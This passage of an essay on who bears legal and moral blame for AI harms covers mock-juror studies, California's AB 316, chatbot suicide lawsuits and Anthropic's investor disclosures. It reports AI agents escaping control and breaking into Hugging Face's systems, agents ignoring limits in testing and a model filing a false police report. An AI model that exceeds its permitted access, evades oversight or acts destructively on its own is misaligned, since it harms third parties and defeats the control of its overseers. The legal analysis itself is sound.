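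The mock jurors' answers provide little support even for the first half. Nguyen and colleagues asked them how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. Their answers correlated only weakly with how much fault they had assigned to the AI system (0.12 and 0.11), and neither correlation could be distinguished from zero. A strong link would probably have shown up, but these correlations may understate the real one, because the questions were about familiar products rather than the systems in the stories, and two thirds of participants said their AI systems felt nothing.

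A company can also receive less blame for harm done by a machine because the machine seems less human than an employee. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which people were told about hiring discrimination against women by either a person or an algorithm. The first study was based on Amazon-developed software that marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases like "women's chess club captain". The participants included a broad sample of the British public and employees of Norwegian technology firms. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality.

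Bigman and colleagues attribute this to motive, because people don't think an algorithm is prejudiced against women. If so, making the algorithm seem more human might make people angrier, perhaps at the company too, which is the opposite of what Joo's first study suggests. Both could be right if people are angrier overall but direct more of it at the machine. The evidence so far doesn't establish that a humanlike AI system generally lowers blame for its company.

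People have some reason to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates, because a prejudiced motive makes discrimination worse and an algorithm has no such motive. But that is a poor reason to excuse a company that never checked its software. The women lose the same jobs either way, and one algorithm can turn away far more applicants than one manager can.

### From a questionnaire to a jury

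Nearly all these experiments use short stories in which the facts are certain. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the developer had ignored its tests, but after a real accident the company has the test results and may not want to release them. People who hear the company's version first might judge the company more kindly than they would in an experiment.

The participants were also unusual. Many regularly take part in paid studies through the website Prolific. The mock jurors all had a university degree and an excellent record on the site, and had passed a test on the meaning of fault. Each judged alone, in under an hour. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then have to persuade one another, which could correct or spread a mistake like the third participant's.

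Making shares of blame total 100 suits a study of juries, which often have to divide blame that way, but it is a poor way to measure moral blame because people must take blame from one party before they can give it to another. When Carro and Lagnado let participants rate each party separately, participants didn't treat blame as a fixed total. In the story where the AI system chose hacking, adding the developer raised the total from about 123 points to 187.

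Some of the 36 per cent who gave the AI system a share of the fault might not have thought to blame it if it hadn't been on the list. A real American jury's list leaves it out, as the mock jurors' list did in the second phase. If some jurors privately blame the machine, nobody can tell from the verdict whether they assigned its share of the fault to the company, the user or the victim.

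## How law separates the machine from those who answer for it

When American juries divide fault, they leave the machine out, because a court can order only people and organisations to pay. A victim who sues over harm done by AI therefore has to connect the harm to a person or an organisation. This sometimes takes more proof than showing that someone deserves blame, and sometimes less.

### Three ways to sue a pharmacy

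Suppose the woman sues in California after the pharmacy's chatbot told her to take ibuprofen with warfarin. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for the state's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, outlines the main kinds of claim.

To win a negligence claim against the chain, she must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. A company breaches its duty if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The chain launched the chatbot without testing it on the questions customers ask every day, so its carelessness should be easy to prove.

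Causation could be harder to prove. The model missed about one dangerous drug combination in fifty. If a careful chain would have tested twenty such combinations before the launch, there is a 67 per cent chance that it would have found no mistakes and launched the same chatbot. A civil court decides what is more likely than not, so on those figures she might lose, even if the chain was careless. If a careful chain would have tested a hundred combinations, the chance of finding no mistakes falls to 13 per cent, and she should win.

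A defendant can also lose a negligence case without deserving much blame. In 1837 an English court held a man liable after his haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages, and said that using his own best judgement was not enough. Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person, so someone who honestly tried but fell short of that standard still has to pay.

In a product liability claim, the woman has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The missing filter might be a design defect, and putting the caution deep in the developer's documentation might be a defect in the warnings. California courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A verdict for her would show that the chatbot, like the cracked bridge, was a bad product,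 but a careful company might also have made it. The developer could reply that these rules don't apply because a chatbot is a service. The committee left open how courts would decide that.

Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employers took every care. If a human assistant had given the advice, the woman would only have to prove that the assistant was negligent while doing their job. This rule doesn't cover a chatbot, because the law doesn't treat it as capable of committing a wrong. Courts could extend the rule by analogy, but a company might then argue that its chatbot had acted outside its duties, as an employer can when a delivery driver hits someone on a private trip. The committee asked whether owners of rogue AI would make this argument.

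### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, required passengers to apply before they flew, and the airline refused him the discount. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including fees.

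News reports quoted Air Canada as saying that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the airline may never have put the argument so boldly. According to the tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity, and rejected it, saying that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

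The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That is a finding of fault, though a mild one, since any large website contains mistakes. The airline's later refusal to pay looks worse, because Moffatt had already shown it the chatbot's answer and it knew what had gone wrong.

Companies also use this argument outside court. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a researcher complained to Glimpse AI that its chatbot had urged a user to die by suicide. The company declined to act and called moderation "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". Glimpse AI trained the chatbot and sells access to it, so the company can hardly present itself as a bystander respecting the chatbot's thoughts.

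### California bars the autonomy defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". California passed the law even though the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI. Every other defence remains available, and the law specifically allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or entities.

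In the case of the man who swallowed a week's tablets because his phone had added a line from a song to his question, the pharmacy chain could not defend itself in California by saying that the chatbot had acted on its own. The chain could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the answer, or that the developer had concealed its test results.

The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored AB 316, argued that an AI system has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could sue only the machine would get nothing. It added that companies would take more care if they knew they would have to pay, and that settling the question in advance would save years of litigation. It compared blaming the AI to a negligent owner blaming his dog. But California makes owners pay for most dog bites even if they weren't negligent, which is a stricter rule than AB 316 applies to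 AI companies.

The Chamber of Progress called the bill premature and said it would discourage investment. TechNet, another trade group, warned that the bill would in practice create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The Assembly committee answered that the bill didn't change what plaintiffs had to prove.

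TechNet had a point about the wording, because the version it and the committee were discussing didn't list the defences that remained, and the Assembly's own analysts expected the bill to stop companies from arguing that their AI had acted unforeseeably. The final law expressly permits evidence on foreseeability. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments ended the opposition.

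This narrow law stops a company from arguing that nobody is liable because nobody directed the machine. Losing that defence doesn't establish that the company was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, so a careful company can win.

### Making the machine a legal person

If an AI system were a legal person, a victim could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" required to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission did not adopt it.

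Companies are legal persons although they have no bodies, and the law could treat an AI system as one too. A system with its own money could pay a victim before anyone had worked out which of twenty firms had made the mistake. But someone would have to give it the money. Suppose the developer gave the pharmacy's chatbot $10,000 and the woman lost $200,000. If she could sue only the chatbot, she would recover 5 per cent of her losses. Legislators could require more money or compulsory insurance, but they could also require the developer to insure itself, without making the chatbot a legal person.

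The Senate committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that personhood might let those who had profited from AI avoid liability for it. Personhood could also complicate AB 316, which lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity". A company might argue that its newly recognised AI was one.

Some states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals. Under these laws a victim won't have to sue a machine, but they leave open whether she should sue the developer or the deployer.

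Granting or refusing a model legal personhood would not show whether it can deserve blame. Anyone can quickly create a legal person by registering a company, but registration doesn't give the company a conscience. Utah's legislators refused AI legal personhood without examining any model's abilities.

### The chatbot death cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

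In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement meant no higher court would rule on the free-speech defence in her case.

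Even if the company had won on free speech, the ruling would have been little evidence of whether it was to blame. The US Supreme Court has protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral with cruel signs, and one can agree with the ruling and still despise what they did. The settlement is also little evidence, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

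The case against OpenAI is more about misuse. 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son Adam explicit instructions for killing himself. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his death resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred users under 18 without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using the chatbot for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had directed Adam to sources of help more than a hundred times.

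In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, it can at most reduce what the company pays. A desperate teenager confiding in a chatbot is hardly extraordinary, and the Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The hundred referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they also suggest that its system kept detecting the danger while the conversations continued.

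So far the legal rule resembles the moral one, since both depend on what the company could foresee. They may differ over the boy himself. A court could in principle reduce the family's compensation if it found him partly at fault, though few people would blame a suicidal child for his death.

States have since followed the families in suing OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's ten-count complaint, filed in June, which includes claims of negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices. Florida is suing five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, and seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October.

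Accusing a company of misleading the public has a practical advantage for a state, which needn't prove that a conversation caused a particular death. Winning on that claim would show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but perhaps not that anyone lied, since some consumer laws also cover honest mistakes. Florida has also sued Altman personally, so it will have to connect him with particular decisions or statements. Showing that he deserves blame as an individual would require the same connection.

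### The suits over escaped agents

Three lawsuits in San Francisco concern the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents:

| Who sued (2026) | Whom | Main claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), September | OpenAI | Unfair business practices, including breaking the state's anti-hacking law | A court order, no damages |
| Four advocacy groups, November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair business practices | A court order |
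| The State of California, November | OpenAI | Public nuisance, and misleading the public about its testing | A court order, repayment of gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation |

*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that LASST, a nonprofit law group, relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents acted alone. But the anti-hacking law applies to someone who gains access "knowingly and without permission", and AB 316 doesn't prove that anyone knew. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST argues both that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

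If the court counted the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, it would be treating the agents much like employees. Critics who say a model can't know anything would win, but on a premise they reject. The ruling would also leave open whether any person at OpenAI was to blame. A finding of wilful blindness would be far more damning, because it would mean people at the company had suspected the truth and avoided finding out.

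LASST also has to explain why it is entitled to sue, since Hugging Face isn't taking part. It says the incident forced it to divert staff and money. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds to sue in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

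The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the story of the rogue machine. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous. It says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

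These are still allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape. That may be enough for a nuisance claim, but it leaves the moral question open, because ignoring a warning is usually worse than missing one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab faces. Some evidence suggests that the problem is general. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. The four advocacy groups sued five companies' AI businesses together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites break-ins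 by OpenAI's agents and a false report to Philadelphia's police that a news story attributed to an Anthropic model.

A common practice can still be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lost barges because his tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although hardly any tugs carried radios. The judge, Learned Hand, said a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

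### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it could face legal claims over rogue agents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), its agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that they could delete data or carry out transactions that are hard to reverse. The company said the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate".

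One reason is that such limits bind only those who agreed to them. If an agent working for the pharmacy chain deletes the records of a clinic that shares the chain's server, the limits don't bind the clinic, because it has signed nothing with Anthropic.

Anthropic also listed questions that courts haven't settled. One is whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which could decide whether a victim has to prove carelessness. Another is when an agent can commit the organisation that uses it, for example if the chain's agent orders 10,000 boxes of the wrong medicine overnight. Most American states have a law that lets automated systems make contracts without human review, but it dates from 1999, when such systems did little more than place routine orders.

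Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he asked whether an innocent user should have to answer for a result that nobody foresaw. If the pharmacy chain had told its agent to order only medicines that were running low, and had set a sensible spending limit, it would be hard to say what else the chain should have done. The developer would be the better candidate for liability, particularly if it had seen the agent ignore such limits in testing.

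Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, including AI systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Like Microsoft's warning about biased data, these disclosures are good evidence of what the company could foresee. They aren't an admission of fault, because companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, even those they are doing their best to reduce.

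### Europe and Colorado

The European Union has settled more of these questions in advance. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. This would help the woman on warfarin a good deal, because the developer holds the evidence about the error rate.

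The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, so someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm would need a different law. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court may have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen is more like the newspaper's tip or faulty software. Faulty software seems closer, because the advice results from how the chatbot works, but a developer will surely argue the opposite.

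If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim collect the whole amount from any one of them. In Colorado, by contrast, each defendant in an injury case has normally paid only for its own share of the fault since 1986, and the state's 2026 law on AI in decisions about things like jobs and loans also divides fault between developers and deployers.

Suppose both companies are liable for the woman's $200,000 loss, with the developer 70 per cent at fault and the chain 30 per cent, and the developer is bankrupt. Under the European rule she can collect the full $200,000 from the chain. In Colorado the chain owes only its own share, $60,000, and she bears the other $140,000 herself.

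Colorado's percentages only set how much each party pays, though they may look like shares of blame. The chain did the same wrong whether or not the developer can pay, and having to pay more in Europe doesn't make it more blameworthy there.

### Whether careful firms should pay

A company that has tested its chatbot for a year and fitted every sensible filter may feel wronged if strict liability makes it pay an injured customer as much as a reckless competitor would. The rule might also lead the company to withdraw a product that does more good than harm, which would hurt its customers too.

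The best reply is that the customer who took a week's tablets was at least as innocent as the company, and one of them has to bear the loss. The company chose to offer the chatbot and profits from it. Unlike the customer, it can also spread the cost of his kidney damage. If one such injury a year costs $200,000 and customers ask half a million questions a year, that comes to 40 cents a question.

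If a careful firm injures one customer a year and a careless competitor injures twenty, the careful firm pays $200,000 and the competitor pays $4 million. This gives firms a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. Victims don't have to prove what a firm's engineers knew, and an order to pay compensation, unlike a conviction, needn't condemn the firm.

Under the European directive, a company is generally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may withhold this defence in some circumstances. A company can't use the defence just because it hadn't read the relevant research.

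The complaint about unfairness is more convincing when a company isn't paid for the good it does. Suppose a charity runs a free chatbot for people who can't get a doctor's appointment, and the chatbot prevents a hundred injuries for each one it causes. Under strict liability, the charity must pay for every injury the chatbot causes but earns nothing for those it prevents, so it may have to close. The United States had a similar problem with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries whether or not the manufacturer was careless.

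A fund like that could work for some uses of AI. But victims who only have to show an injury don't need to find out what the developer knew, and lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can obtain a company's test results. Legislators who set up such a fund would be wise to let victims sue for carelessness as well.
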